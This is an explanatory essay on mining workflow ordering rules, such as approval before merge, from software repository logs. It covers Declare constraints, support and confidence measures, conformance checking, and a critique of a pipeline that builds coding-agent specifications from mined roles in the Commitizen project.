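# Learning Workflow Norms for Coding Agents from Developers' Process Logs

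## Event logs, ordering rules and norms

Process mining is a family of methods for working out how people carry out a process from the records their computer systems keep. According to *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023), researchers wrote the first algorithms in the late 1990s, and more than 40 vendors sold process mining software by 2023. Most early uses were in business, such as processing purchase orders and insurance claims. Software development is a natural next application because developers do much of their work through systems that timestamp it.

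Software teams also follow rules about order that they often never write down, such as running the tests before asking for a review and waiting for the review before merging. New developers learn these rules by watching their colleagues, but a coding agent (an AI system that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes by calling tools) cannot learn them this way. If an algorithm could recover the rules from process logs, a team could give them to an agent as instructions or check the agent's work against them afterwards. Both uses depend on the recovered rules being the ones competent developers hold each other to.

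### One change, from issue to release

Suppose the checkout page of a web shop crashes when a customer enters a discount code twice. Ana, who runs customer support, opens an issue, a numbered report in the team's issue tracker. The tracker records who opened it and when, and later every label, assignment and comment. Ben fixes the bug and saves the fix as a commit in Git, the version-control system, which records the author, time, message and changed files. He pushes the commit to a hosting platform such as GitHub and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the main branch. The push starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the software, runs the tests and records the result with the commit. Chloe reads the change and approves it, and the platform records her approval. Ben merges the change, which updates the main branch in Git and adds a merge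 event to the pull request. Chloe later publishes version 2.1, which adds a tag in Git and a release entry on the platform.

One bug fix has now left records in four systems, though a single vendor may run them all. An analyst can join records that refer to each other. For example, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* that a commit can name the issues and pull requests it concerns. Older open-source data is often harder to join. Mukala (2023) complains in *Mining Reviews in Open Source Code for Developers Trail* that commits, code reviews and mailing lists come with no link between them.

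When combined, the records form an event log, which is a list of timestamped events, each with an activity, who did it and the case or objects it belongs to. The six invented events below are from Ana's bug. Ben's fix also happened to resolve an older issue, number 15.

| Time | Activity | Who | Issue | Commit | Pull request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon 09:10 | open issue | Ana | 12 | – | – |
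| Mon 15:30 | push commit | Ben | 12, 15 | c7 | – |
| Mon 15:52 | pass CI | CI server | – | c7 | 20 |
| Tue 10:05 | approve | Chloe | 12, 15 | – | 20 |
| Tue 10:20 | merge | Ben | 12, 15 | c7 | 20 |
| Thu 16:00 | release | Chloe | – | c7 | – |

A case is the unit by which the analyst groups events, and a trace is the ordered sequence of events in one case. For a coding agent, one run gives one trace. If each pull request is a case, the trace of pull request 20 is ⟨pass CI, approve, merge⟩. If each issue is a case, the trace of issue 12 is ⟨open issue, push commit, approve, merge⟩, and the CI run and the release are left out because neither refers to an issue. The data don't determine which choice is right. For open-source projects, Mukala suggests cases such as one contributor's commits over some period, the messages on one topic, and the commits about one bug.

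An object-centric event log lets the analyst postpone the choice. In the standard that Berti and colleagues define, an event has exactly one type and one timestamp but may belong to any number of objects, such as a commit, an issue and a pull request. The table above is a log of this type. Traditional process mining tools need exactly one case per event, so the analyst must first flatten the log onto one type of object, and Berti and colleagues warn that this can produce misleading results. If the table is flattened onto issues, Chloe's single approval and Ben's single merge each appear twice, under issue 12 and under issue 15. A more serious error arises when Ben fixes one issue with two pull requests, Chloe approves the first, and Ben later merges the second without review. In the issue's trace, an approval comes before both merges, so the rule "no merge without an earlier approval" appears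 to hold.

A directly-follows graph is the simplest thing to compute from a set of traces. It has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second came immediately after the first in at least one case. PM4Py, a widely used Python library, stores the graph as pairs of activities with the number of times each pair occurred.

### Ordering rules in Declare

A directly-follows graph shows which activity tends to come next, whereas an ordering rule states which activity must come before or after another, possibly with plenty of other work in between. In process mining, such rules are usually written in Declare, a collection of constraint templates with blanks for the activities. A flowchart permits only the paths it lists, but Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) explain in *Declarative Process Specifications* that Declare lets people do anything that violates no constraint.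 This suits software work, where two bug fixes seldom take the same path.

Each template has an exact meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which is ordinary logic plus a few operators about position in a sequence. Each position in a trace contains exactly one event. G p means p holds at every position from here to the end of the trace. F p means p holds here or at some later position. p U q, read "p until q", means q holds at some position and p holds at every position before it.

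| Template | In words | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| precedence(a, b) | b occurs only if a has occurred before it | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | ⟨a, c, b⟩, ⟨a, c⟩ | ⟨b, a⟩ |
| response(a, b) | after every a, a b follows at some point | G(a → F b) | ⟨a, a, b⟩, ⟨b, c⟩ | ⟨a, b, a⟩ |
| succession(a, b) | both of the above | precedence(a, b) ∧ response(a, b) | ⟨a, c, b⟩ | ⟨b, a, b⟩, ⟨a, c⟩ |

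The precedence formula includes "or never b" because its other part, ¬b U a, is true only if a occurs at some point. Without "or never b", a pull request that Ben abandons before anyone approves it would violate "no merge without an earlier approval", even though nobody merged it. *Time to Reason* (2026), a paper on neurosymbolic learning, gives precedence in this two-part form. Di Ciccio and Montali use an equivalent formula about the past, which requires that whenever b occurs, a has occurred earlier.

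Precedence also does not guarantee that the reviewer saw everything that was merged. The trace ⟨approve, push commit, merge⟩ satisfies precedence(approve, merge), even though Chloe never saw the last commit. Declare has stricter variants. Alternate precedence requires a new approval for each merge, but it still accepts this trace because there is only one merge. Chain precedence requires the approval to come immediately before the merge, so it rejects the trace, but it also rejects traces with a harmless comment between approval and merge. "We review before we merge" does not specify which of these constraints the team means, so anyone who translates it into a formula has to decide.

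### When a rule applies, and how often it holds

A pull request that nobody merges satisfies "no merge without an earlier approval" only because the rule never applied. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. To distinguish it from real compliance, process miners give each rule an activation, which is the event that makes the rule apply, and a target, which is the condition that must then be true. The activation is a for response(a, b) and b, the later event, for precedence(a, b). *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) explains that b is the activation for precedence because its occurrence requires a to have occurred before.

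The activation has to be specified alongside the formula, because the formula alone does not determine it. Di Ciccio and Montali show this by rewriting response(a, b) as "either a never happens, or some b occurs after which a never happens". This version is true of exactly the same traces as the original, but neither event in it looks like a trigger.

A rule's support in a log is the share of cases in which the rule applies and holds. Its confidence is the share of occasions on which it holds, among those on which it applies. For example, a team has a log of 100 pull requests. It closed 60 without merging them and merged the other 40 pull requests, 38 after an approval and 2 without one. The rule "no merge without an earlier approval" then has a support of 38/100, or 0.38, and a confidence of 38/40, or 0.95.

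Those figures follow Di Ciccio and Montali's trace-based definitions, but tools differ, particularly on support. Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, define support as the fraction of all traces that satisfy the formula, even if only vacuously. The 60 unmerged pull requests then count as satisfying the rule, which raises support to 0.98. Donadello, Riva and colleagues (2022), in *Declare4Py*, use the same fraction to decide which rules their Python library keeps. *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021) instead defines support as the fraction of all events at which activation and target both hold. If the 100 pull requests contain 1,000 events in total, support falls to 0.038. The same rule in the same log can therefore have a support of 0.98, 0.38 or 0.038, depending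 on the definition.

Confidence varies less, and in this example it is 0.95 whether one counts cases or events, because no pull request has more than one merge. The two counts give different results when a rule applies many times in one case. Di Ciccio and Montali compare a trace that breaks a rule on one of ten occasions with a trace that breaks it on all eight. Each trace is a single failure when counting cases, but counting events gives the first a confidence of 0.9 and the second a confidence of zero.

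A mined rule is an ordering rule that an algorithm found in a log, usually by trying templates on pairs of activities and keeping the resulting rules that score above a threshold on these measures. Calling a rule "mined" does not imply that anyone regards it as binding.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking means comparing a trace with a model or a set of rules and locating the deviations. For Declare rules, Donadello and colleagues' library reports how many times each rule applied, held and was broken in each trace. For a flowchart-like model, PM4Py can compute an alignment, which matches the events of the trace to the steps of the model as closely as possible. If the model has a review step but the trace goes straight from CI to merge, the alignment shows the deviation as an unmatched review step.

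Vacuity is a problem here too. Declare4Py's tutorial *Conformance Checking with a DECLARE model* describes a setting, consider_vacuity, that counts traces in which a rule never applied as satisfied when it is on and as violated when it is off. With the setting off, 62 of the 100 pull requests in the example would fail the approval rule, even though 60 of those were never merged, so it is safer to rely on the counts of actual violations.

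An analyst may also want to check a case that is still running. Di Ciccio and Montali distinguish four states a rule can be in during a case, which are currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. "No merge without an earlier approval" begins as currently satisfied, since a breach could still come. An approval makes it permanently satisfied, while a merge with no approval makes it permanently violated. The rule response(fail CI, push commit) requires somebody to push a new commit after a failed test run. A failed run makes this rule currently violated, and the next commit makes it currently satisfied again. A monitor can therefore stop a forbidden merge when somebody attempts it, but it cannot confirm a breach of an "eventually" rule like the second one until the case is over. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that checks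 the tool calls of AI agents against Declare-style rules. Because of this limit, the system tests what it can before each call and leaves the "eventually" rules until the run has ended.

### Regularities, norms, policies and gates

These calculations don't measure what developers think of a breach. If approvals repeatedly come before merges, the pattern could have several explanations, and which one is correct matters a good deal to anyone who wants to turn it into a rule.

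An ordering rule could be a mere regularity, something people usually do. Perhaps Ana likes to thank developers, so nearly every merge in Ben's team comes after a comment from her. A mining algorithm would find precedence(comment, merge) with high confidence. Nobody on the team would object to a merge without the comment, and most have probably never noticed the pattern.

A workflow norm is an ordering rule that team members expect each other to follow, and they treat breaking it as a fault. The main evidence for a norm is how people react when someone breaks it. For example, if Ben merges a change without review, Chloe asks him why, and he apologises or reverts it. A rule can have low confidence in the log and still be a norm. A team may, for instance, sincerely agree that a bug fix should start with a failing test, but skip the test whenever a deadline is near.

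A written policy is a sentence in a document, such as a line in a contributing guide that requires two approvals. Developers may follow it, or they may have forgotten it exists. Instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, also contain written policies, whether or not the human developers follow them.

A technical gate makes the breach impossible. A common example is a protected branch, where an administrator sets conditions, such as one approval and a passing CI run, and the hosting platform blocks every merge that does not meet them.

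Gates, such as branch protection, produce the cleanest patterns in a log, but these patterns are the least informative about developers' norms. Suppose a repository has 400 merges, all made after an approval, so the rule that approval precedes merging has a confidence of 1. If the branch was protected throughout, the confidence would be 1 whether developers valued review or considered it a waste of time, because none of them could merge without approval. The pattern also doesn't show that anybody read the code, since an approval clicked after four seconds still allows the merge. The protection is some evidence that an administrator once wanted reviews, but that evidence is in the repository's settings rather than the sequence of events.

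To learn about the team's attitudes, an analyst would have to look at evidence the gate does not control: whether developers request reviews on unprotected branches, what happens after an administrator bypasses the rule, and what developers say when asked. An imperfect record can be more useful for this purpose than a perfect one. Two unapproved merges out of 40, each followed by a complaint and a revert, are better evidence of a norm than 400 out of 400 merges approved behind a gate.

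The literature does not always distinguish mined rules from norms. Bala and colleagues describe the constraints they mine from a repository as "normative", but these are mined rules. An event log alone rarely shows whether developers treat breaches of such rules as faults.

### Four positions and three questions

There are four main positions on what to do with mined rules. The most modest is that repository logs show how developers work, often better than manuals or memory do. Bala and colleagues go further and build specifications for agents from mined rules. A third position is to leave the agent's instructions alone and use mined rules to audit its work, by comparing them with its trajectory, the full record of a run with its tool calls, their results and any recorded reasoning. Elkoussy and Perez already audit agents against ordering rules, though they derive the rules from known correct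 runs and not from developers' logs. Sceptics would start from written rules and human review, and treat a mined rule as a suggestion for a person to accept or reject. People who hold these positions disagree about whether the logs record enough of the work, since a conversation in person leaves no event. They also disagree about whether common practice is acceptable practice, because mining could turn a team's bad habits into rules. The third question is whether ordering rules that people made for each other suit an agent, which may edit and test the same file fifty times before anyone looks at the result.

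## The case that repository logs reveal how developers work

To learn how a team works, process-mining researchers trust records of what its members did more than its manual or interviews. In *Process Mining Framework for Software Processes*, Rubin, Günther and colleagues (2007) argue that a team should base process improvements on what its members did, not on what they say about it. Usually a process engineer designs a model from experience and standard methods, and expects everyone to follow it. Rubin and colleagues object that the model may not match how the company works, that people have a limited ability to notice the mismatch, and that practitioners have no part in the design. They propose deriving a model from the commit history instead and showing it to the process engineer, who then decides what to change. The idea has roots in software engineering. Rubin and colleagues date the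 first papers that really addressed the problem to about 1995, when Cook and colleagues began to analyse recorded behaviour in that field.

Records also have practical advantages. Bala and colleagues point out that developers produce them as a by-product of doing the work, so nobody has to recall what they did. An analyst can include every merged pull request and can easily repeat the analysis next month.

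Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, read the contribution guides of 72 very active GitHub projects that used CI, then compared the written rules with four weeks of activity from the 53 projects whose data they could access. About 68% of the 53 projects told contributors to work through pull requests, but developers in 52 of them also committed directly to the main branch with no linked pull request. These direct commits made up 93% of the total on average, with a median of 99%. Developers reopened pull requests in 68% of the projects, though there was no advice in the guides on when or why to do so. About a quarter of the 72 guides prescribed no workflow.

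The 93% figure may overstate how often developers bypassed pull requests. Elazhary and colleagues linked commits to pull requests through references developers had written, so a commit looks like a direct commit if nobody mentioned its pull request. Some guides may also apply only to outside contributors, in which case core developers who commit directly aren't violating them. But such a guide would still describe the team's work poorly. An agent that followed it would learn how outsiders submit changes, which may not be how most changes reach the main branch.

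Developers can also be wrong about how they work. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (Caldeira, Brito e Abreu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that monitored thousands of developers in four code editors. The developers spent about a quarter of their time on tests but believed they spent half, so interviewing them would have produced the wrong figure.

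### From raw records to a model

An analyst begins by extracting events. *A Process Mining-Based System For The Analysis and Prediction of Software Development* (Dorado, Folgueira and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeSight, a system that does this for GitHub. CodeSight requests the list of pull requests, then the commits in each one, then the runs of GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Each pull request record has separate columns for the dates it was opened, merged and closed, and CodeSight's scripts turn each date into an event, stored as its own row with an activity name. Commit hashes, which identify commits in Git, link the CI runs to the right pull requests.

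The analyst then chooses what counts as a case, which limits the rules that can be found. CodeSight treats each pull request as a case. Its log can show whether a CI run came before a merge, but not whether developers open an issue before they start coding, because it contains no issue events. Caldeira and colleagues treat one developer's session in the code editor as a case, which suits questions about personal habits but leaves out the developer's colleagues.

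The analyst then has to label the events. The log in Rubin and colleagues' example contains file names but no activities, so they use text patterns to match files to activities. A file with "/models/" in its path, "design" in its name and the ending ".mdl" becomes a design event. The analyst also has to decide how specific the labels should be. If the analyst labels every commit "push commit", the algorithm cannot find a rule about writing a failing test first, because a commit that adds a test looks like any other commit. The analyst would have to separate test commits from the rest by the files they change.

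The analyst must also match identities across systems. Ben may appear under a nickname on GitHub and under his work email in the issue tracker, and until somebody matches the two, no algorithm can check whether the person who approved a change also wrote it. Work items need matching too. *Process Mining from Jira Issues at a Large Company* (Coremans, Klomp and colleagues, 2023) started with 26,109 issues from Jira, a widely used issue tracker. Some teams had copied a bug report for every repository that needed a change, and removing duplicates left 14,739 issues. Software at the company also moved many issues from one status to the next by rules the teams had set, though it sometimes failed to do so. An analyst who counts those moves as human decisions will mistake the automation for a habit.

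Once the log is clean, the analyst runs a discovery algorithm, which produces a graph, a flowchart-like model or a list of rules. The first result from a software log is often a "spaghetti model", process miners' term for a diagram with too many crossing arrows to read. Analysts usually respond by filtering out rare behaviour. Coremans and colleagues, for instance, hid states and actions that occurred in fewer than 5% or 10% of issues.

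Filtering makes a diagram readable, but it also deletes the exceptions. In Coremans and colleagues' diagram for a team with the pseudonym Jaguar, a feature moves to "in progress" only after somebody has assigned it to a release. The diagram leaves out the rare paths, some of which may break this apparent precedence rule. An analyst should therefore compute a rule's confidence before filtering.

### Models and rules

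Rubin and colleagues explain discovery with a log of three projects. After labelling, the traces are ⟨design, code, test, review⟩, ⟨design, test, code, review⟩ and ⟨design, verify, code, review⟩. Their algorithm first draws a diagram of the states a project can be in, where a state is the set of documents developers have committed so far. The first two projects take different routes from {design} to {design, code, test}, then both continue to the review.

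The algorithm then converts this diagram into a Petri net. A Petri net has a box for each activity, and the circles between boxes can hold tokens. An activity can happen when every circle leading into it holds a token. The activity uses up those tokens and places a new one in each circle it leads to. The design step can place tokens in two circles at once, so coding and testing can be on parallel branches, and the net does not have to list both orders.

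The resulting net allows exactly the three traces in the log. Rubin and colleagues can also loosen it by adding a step between two states that differ by a single document. The looser net allows ⟨design, code, verify, review⟩, a sequence no project followed. Three traces are too few to tell whether allowing it is a sensible generalisation or a mistake.

Suppose a fourth project returns to the design after some of the coding, which gives ⟨design, code, design, test, review⟩. Both nets reject this trace because neither allows a second design step. An analyst could add a loop, but the next project may depart from the net in some other way. Declare rules handle this variation better, because precedence(design, code) and response(code, review) hold in the fourth trace as well as in the three original ones.

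Real logs contain many such departures. Dorado and colleagues found 271 different sequences of events among 835 pull requests, about one for every three. A flowchart covering all 271 would be unreadable, and one covering only the most common few would make many ordinary pull requests look like deviations.

Rules have drawbacks too. Seven activities form 42 ordered pairs, so precedence and response rules alone give 84 candidates. Some high-scoring rules will be trivial, such as the rule that developers open a pull request before merging it. A list of rules also gives no overview, whereas a diagram can show where work waits and which path most cases take. But the list is more useful for checking whether an agent's run followed a particular order.

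### Ten merged pull requests

Suppose Ben's team merged ten pull requests last month. Before the merge, eight had an approval and nine had a passing CI run. Reviewers requested changes once in each of five pull requests, and a new commit followed the request in four of them. Three Declare rules describe these patterns.

| Rule | Occasions on which it applies | Occasions on which it holds | Confidence |
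| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| precedence(approve, merge) | 10 merges | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| precedence(pass CI, merge) | 10 merges | 9 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| response(request change, push commit) | 5 requests | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

If the analyst keeps rules with a confidence of at least 0.85, only the CI rule remains. Someone who saw only that rule might conclude that the team insists on passing tests and is relaxed about review.

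That conclusion would depend on a single pull request, since one more approval would have raised the approval rule to 0.90. Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion in a small sample, gives a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.94 for the approval rule and 0.60 to 0.98 for the CI rule. The interval for the change-request rule is wider, at 0.38 to 0.96, because the rule applied only five times. Ten pull requests are too few to distinguish these rules from one another.

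Decisions earlier in the procedure can also change the result. For example, one of the two unapproved merges might have come from a bot that updates version numbers, with a passing CI run and no changes requested by a reviewer. If the analyst excludes the bot's pull request, the approval rule and the CI rule each have a confidence of 8/9, or 0.89, and both meet the cut-off.

The choice of measure can also change which rules a tool keeps. If the tool filters by support and counts vacuous cases as successes, the change-request rule scores 0.90. At the same cut-off of 0.85, the tool would keep the CI rule and the change-request rule and drop the approval rule.

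A researcher who only wants to describe the team can publish all three confidences along with the counts, so none of this is a serious problem for them. It becomes serious when someone needs a yes or no for each rule, as people do when they build agents from mined rules.

### What researchers have recovered from real projects

*Process Mining Software Repositories* (Poncin, Serebrenik and van den Brand, 2011) describes FRASR, a tool that combines events from several repositories into one log. But much of the research on real projects has followed bug reports through a single issue tracker.

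In one such project, the documentation was largely accurate. Kouzari and Stamelos, in *Process Mining for Process Conformance Checking in an OSS Project*, examined more than 19,000 bugs recorded over 15 years in Koha, an open-source library management system. Their first diagram was unreadable, so they kept only the most common activities. They also removed 283 early bugs for which the tracker held only a closing record. In the resulting diagram, the most common path began with a request for sign-off, followed by sign-off, a quality check, inclusion in the main and stable versions, and closure. Kouzari and Stamelos judged this very similar to the process that the project describes in its blogs and wikis.

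They reached that judgement by looking at the diagrams after filtering, so it applies to the main path and doesn't show that nearly every bug followed the documented steps. The most common departure, in about 4% of cases, was a bug that went straight to resolved and closed. Even so, Koha's developers evidently follow their own documentation much more closely than the developers in Elazhary and colleagues' sample do. Finding out which kind of project Koha was required looking at the records.

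Coremans and colleagues studied issues from March 2021 to June 2022 from 24 teams that write electron-microscope software at Thermo Fisher Scientific, and found large differences between the teams. The teams said they intended to follow standard processes. Yet one team, given the pseudonym Bison, marked features as done without a test by someone else, while another, Jaguar, had an optional testing step. In about 10% of Jaguar's cases, a finished feature went back to testing, on average after three days, and the researchers could not tell whether this was rework or a clerical error. If an analyst pooled the logs of all 24 teams, the resulting rules might describe none of them. For the same reason, a rule mined from one team's log is weak evidence about how another team in the same company works.

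An issue tracker contains little about what a developer does between picking up a bug and committing a fix, but code editors can supply that detail. Caldeira and colleagues asked 37 students to solve six Python problems in four hours, and a plug-in recorded their commands in PyCharm, a code editor. An automatic judge ran the students' answers and accepted or rejected them, much as a CI server does. The plug-in and the judge together produced about 106,000 events. The researchers sorted the sessions into behaviour profiles, which they call fingerprints, and drew a directly-follows graph for each student.

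The eight most successful students had six different profiles. The top two balanced editing with running their programs and moving around the code, and seldom submitted an answer until they were fairly sure of it. Another successful student mostly skipped running the program and sent the code straight to the judge. This variety suggests that it will be hard to extract a common order of work from competent developers, at least at the level of single commands.

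Caldeira and colleagues also report that the graphs of the five weakest students were significantly simpler than those of the five strongest. The difference was no longer significant when they compared the top and bottom eight. The groups are small and the result depends on the cutoff, so it would be unwise to treat a simple graph as a sign of a poor programmer.

CodeSight, developed by Dorado and colleagues, follows each pull request from its first commit to deployment in a development environment. They tested it on the repositories of their employer, Inverbis Analytics, which develops a process mining platform. The 835 pull requests took an average of 7 days and 14 hours. CodeSight also predicts whether an unfinished pull request will meet its deadline, and it was right for 119 of the 126 pull requests in the test set. That accuracy is useful for planning, but the predictions don't show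 which steps must come before others. *Process mining software engineering practices* (Nogueira and Zenha Rela, 2024) also applies process mining to deployment pipelines, and Dorado and colleagues credit it with showing handovers, rework loops and departures from the expected path.

CodeSight's log includes CI runs, so an analyst could use it to compute the confidence of the rule that CI passes before a merge. The activities that Dorado and colleagues list are opening a pull request, committing, running a workflow, merging and closing. They don't include approval, although GitHub records it, so an analyst could not use those activities alone to compute the confidence of the approval rule.

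The studies differ in what they recovered, and few of them included any record of automated tests.

| Study | Events | What the researchers recovered | CI events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin and colleagues | commits in three example projects | a Petri net, with no separate ordering rules | no |
| Elazhary and colleagues | GitHub activity in 53 projects | a description, compared with written guides | none listed, though all the projects used CI |
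| Kouzari and Stamelos | Koha bug reports | a life cycle | no |
| Coremans and colleagues | Jira issues of 24 teams | life cycles that differ by team | no |
| Caldeira and colleagues | editor commands and submitted answers | a description of individual habits | a judge that resembles CI |
| Dorado and colleagues | pull requests, commits and workflow runs | a description and a deadline prediction | yes |

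Gupta (2020), in *Improving Software Maintenance Ticket Resolution Using Process Mining (Extended Abstract)*, came closer to testing an ordering rule. Gupta combined data from the issue tracker, code-review system and version-control system of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, but used no CI events. Gupta says a developer should ideally report an issue first, then submit a patch for review, then commit it, so that others can trace the reason for every change. In around 14% of cases, the report came after the patch or the commit. The report-first rule therefore has a confidence of about 0.86, and would narrowly meet the 0.85 cut-off in the ten-pull-request example.

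Late reports were also associated with more patch revisions and a longer time to resolution. Gupta doesn't establish why. Developers may put off filing the report when a problem is urgent or confusing, and such problems would take longer to fix regardless of when the report was filed. The confidence of 0.86 also doesn't show whether Chromium's developers object to late reports.

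## The case for building agent specifications from mined rules

An agent's specification sets out which tasks it should take on, which it should leave alone and when it must wait for a person. Bala and colleagues argue that these limits should come from the history of the project the agent will work on. Frameworks for teams of agents, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, give every project the same roles, including programmer, reviewer and tester, though projects have different needs. A safety-critical system may need formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements, while a small utility doesn't. These roles can also be too broad or too narrow. An agent that does everything a human team member does is hard to build and test, while many single-task agents would need constant coordination.

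Elazhary and colleagues regard written guides as incomplete. *PyStack't*, by Bosmans, Peeperkorn and De Smedt, makes the same point, arguing that much of an open-source project's process is hidden in its activity logs. DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, proposes that agents learn an individual's workflow in a similar way, by process mining the version histories of the person's documents, slides and code.

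Bala and colleagues built a pipeline called PM4AA (Process Mining for Agentic AI) and tried it on a real project. The pipeline needs a substantial project history, so a new project could only borrow another project's agents as templates and adapt them later.

### From a repository to an agent

The pipeline starts with PyStack't, a Python package by Bosmans and colleagues that downloads a repository's activity from GitHub. The result is an object-centric event log whose objects are issues, commits and users.

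PM4AA then classifies each commit by type of task. Many projects follow a standard called Conventional Commits, in which a message begins with a prefix such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a bug fix or "docs" for documentation. PM4AA uses a text pattern to match the prefix and sort the commit into one of ten classes. If Ben writes "fix(checkout): accept repeated discount codes", it files his commit under defect resolution, but it cannot classify a message like "stop the checkout crash" because it has no prefix.

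PM4AA assigns each user exactly one role by applying a list of tests in a fixed order. Accounts that GitHub marks as automated become bots. Users who have never committed anything become issue reporters. Users with at least 20 commits across at least three classes of task become maintainers. Everyone else gets the role that matches their most common class of task, such as technical writer or quality engineer, or becomes a contributor if no other role fits. Bala and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement. They also wrote the list of roles themselves, so the project's history determines who fills each role but not which roles are on the list.

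Next, PM4AA makes a separate log for each role, containing every event in which somebody with that role took part. It mines each log in three ways:

- A directly-follows graph shows which activities the role performs and on which objects. The pipeline drops activities and arrows that fall below about 2% of the role's events.
- An algorithm called Inductive Miner produces a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes.
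- A Declare miner flattens the log onto issues and keeps constraints with a support of at least 0.5. It skips roles with fewer than two activities.

GPT-4-mini, a language model, also writes a description of each role from statistics such as how often each activity occurs and which activities follow each other. These statistics do not include the Declare constraints.

Finally, IBM BOB, a coding assistant, receives the graphs, flowcharts, constraints and descriptions, with a prompt to design a matching application in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A mined rule therefore affects an agent only if BOB writes it into the code, and no step in the pipeline checks whether the finished agent obeys the rules.

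### Eight roles and five agents

Bala and colleagues applied PM4AA to Commitizen, an open-source tool that helps developers write commit messages in the Conventional Commits format. The log runs from November 2017 to November 2025 and has 21,488 events, 1,459 issues, 2,765 commits and 589 user records. Even here, the pipeline could classify only 1,721 commits, or 62%. It would probably classify a smaller share in projects whose developers care less about commit messages.

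The pipeline found users for eight roles, and BOB turned these roles into five agents. An event can involve people with different roles, so the event counts below add up to slightly more than the total number of events.

| Mined role | User records | Events | Resulting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| issue reporter | 425 | 16,037 | issue reporter |
| bot | 6 | 3,394 | bot workflow |
| maintainer | 8 | 2,149 | implementation |
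| contributor | 66 | 236 | implementation |
| quality engineer | 37 | 194 | quality |
| feature developer | 20 | 100 | implementation |
| technical writer | 23 | 71 | technical writer |
| DevOps engineer | 4 | 15 | implementation |

The implementation agent combines four roles because, according to Bala and colleagues, the application needed a practical worker more than a faithful copy of the organisation. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it weakens the argument against fixed roles, since a team with an implementer, a tester and a documentation writer could have come from a textbook. Bala and colleagues concede as much when they say they did not compare their agents with standard ones because the standard roles would overlap too much with the mined ones.

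Some of the logs are also very small. The technical writer's log has 71 events from 23 user records over eight years, or about three events per record. Bala and colleagues advise treating the specifications for roles with so little data as exploratory.

### Few ordering rules survived

Only the logs of issue reporters and bots yielded informative Declare constraints. The other six roles each had a single type of activity in their logs, and an ordering rule needs two types.

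That single activity must be committing, because the events of those six roles add up to exactly 2,765, the number of commits in the log. According to the log, Commitizen's eight maintainers never commented on an issue, reviewed a change or merged a pull request in eight years. Yet the typical paths of the issue reporters, who by definition never commit, include reviewing, merging and closing. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository merge, so some of these issue reporters were probably maintainers.

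The likely cause is duplicate identities. According to *Extracting object-centric event logs from GitHub*, a page of PyStack't's documentation, commits often have no link to a GitHub account. PyStack't then creates a user from the committer's name, so one person can have two records. In Ben's team, Chloe could be a maintainer under the name in her commits and an issue reporter under her GitHub account. Bala and colleagues list the limit of one role per user as a weakness, because it keeps a maintainer's documentation work out of the technical writer's log. But letting users hold several roles would not fix this problem if the same person appears as two users.

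Splitting the log by role would hide rules that involve more than one role, even if every developer were identified correctly. Suppose PM4AA classified Ben as a feature developer and Chloe as a maintainer. For issue 12, Ben's log would contain ⟨push commit, merge⟩ and Chloe's would contain ⟨approve⟩. Neither log has both an approval and a merge, so the miner could not find the rule "no merge without an earlier approval" in either. Many workflow norms concern handovers like this one, where one person has to wait for another. To recover them, an analyst would have to mine the whole log first and then assign the rules to roles.

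The support threshold is another weak point. PyStack't stores pull requests as issues, so a log flattened onto issues mixes the two. In a hypothetical log of 100 such "issues", 60 are bug reports and 40 are merged pull requests, only 10 of which were approved before the merge. The approval rule holds vacuously for the bug reports because they are never merged. If a miner counts these vacuous cases as satisfied, the rule has a support of 0.70 and clears the 0.5 cut-off, although developers broke it in three out of four merges. If the miner doesn't count them as satisfied but still divides by all 100 issues, support cannot exceed 0.40, and the rule would fail even if every merge had an approval. Bala and colleagues do not report which definition they used.

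The one constraint they print, "closed occurs at least once", isn't an ordering rule, since it mentions only one activity. We may not learn much about Commitizen from it either, because PyStack't downloads only closed issues, so every issue in the full log has a closing event whatever the project's habits are. In the log of a single role, the constraint would at most indicate that people or bots with that role closed a good share of the issues they were involved in.

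Bala and colleagues say that the Declare results contributed "policy checks and approval gating" to the final application. They don't print a mined rule about approval, so it is unclear whether those gates came from Commitizen's history or from the language models' general knowledge that software teams review changes.

### Where the agent's instructions came from

The issue reporter agent's specification gives a better idea of what mining contributed. It has five lines on what the agent should do and two on what it should avoid. The lines are not labeled by origin, but comparing them with the log suggests where each came from.

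| Line in the specification | Closest match in the log | Likely origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do suggest labels, assignees and milestones | people label and assign issues | mined activities |
| Do ask clarifying questions | people comment, but the log omits the text | language model |
| Do summarise the issue's intent and missing context | none | language model |
| Do detect duplicates | none among the role's listed activities | language model |
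| Do prepare issues for later work | none | language model |
| Don't make deep code changes directly | people in this role have no commits | the hand-written definition of the role |
| Don't close issues without strong evidence that they are resolved | people close issues, but no event records the evidence | language model |

PM4AA put users in this group because they had no commits, so the line about code changes restates the grouping criterion and isn't a finding about the project. The record also shows only that these users didn't change code, and a person or a program had to turn that into an instruction not to. The line about closing issues comes closest to an ordering rule, since it requires evidence before closure. However, a Declare miner can only relate activities that are in the log, and "strong resolution evidence" isn't one of them. If anything, the printed constraint favors closing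 issues over waiting for evidence, since it requires a closing event.

The specification also leaves out merging, although mining found that reviewing and merging are part of the issue reporters' typical paths. The omission is sensible, since nobody would want an intake assistant to merge code, but it means that general ideas about what such an assistant should do took precedence over the project's record.

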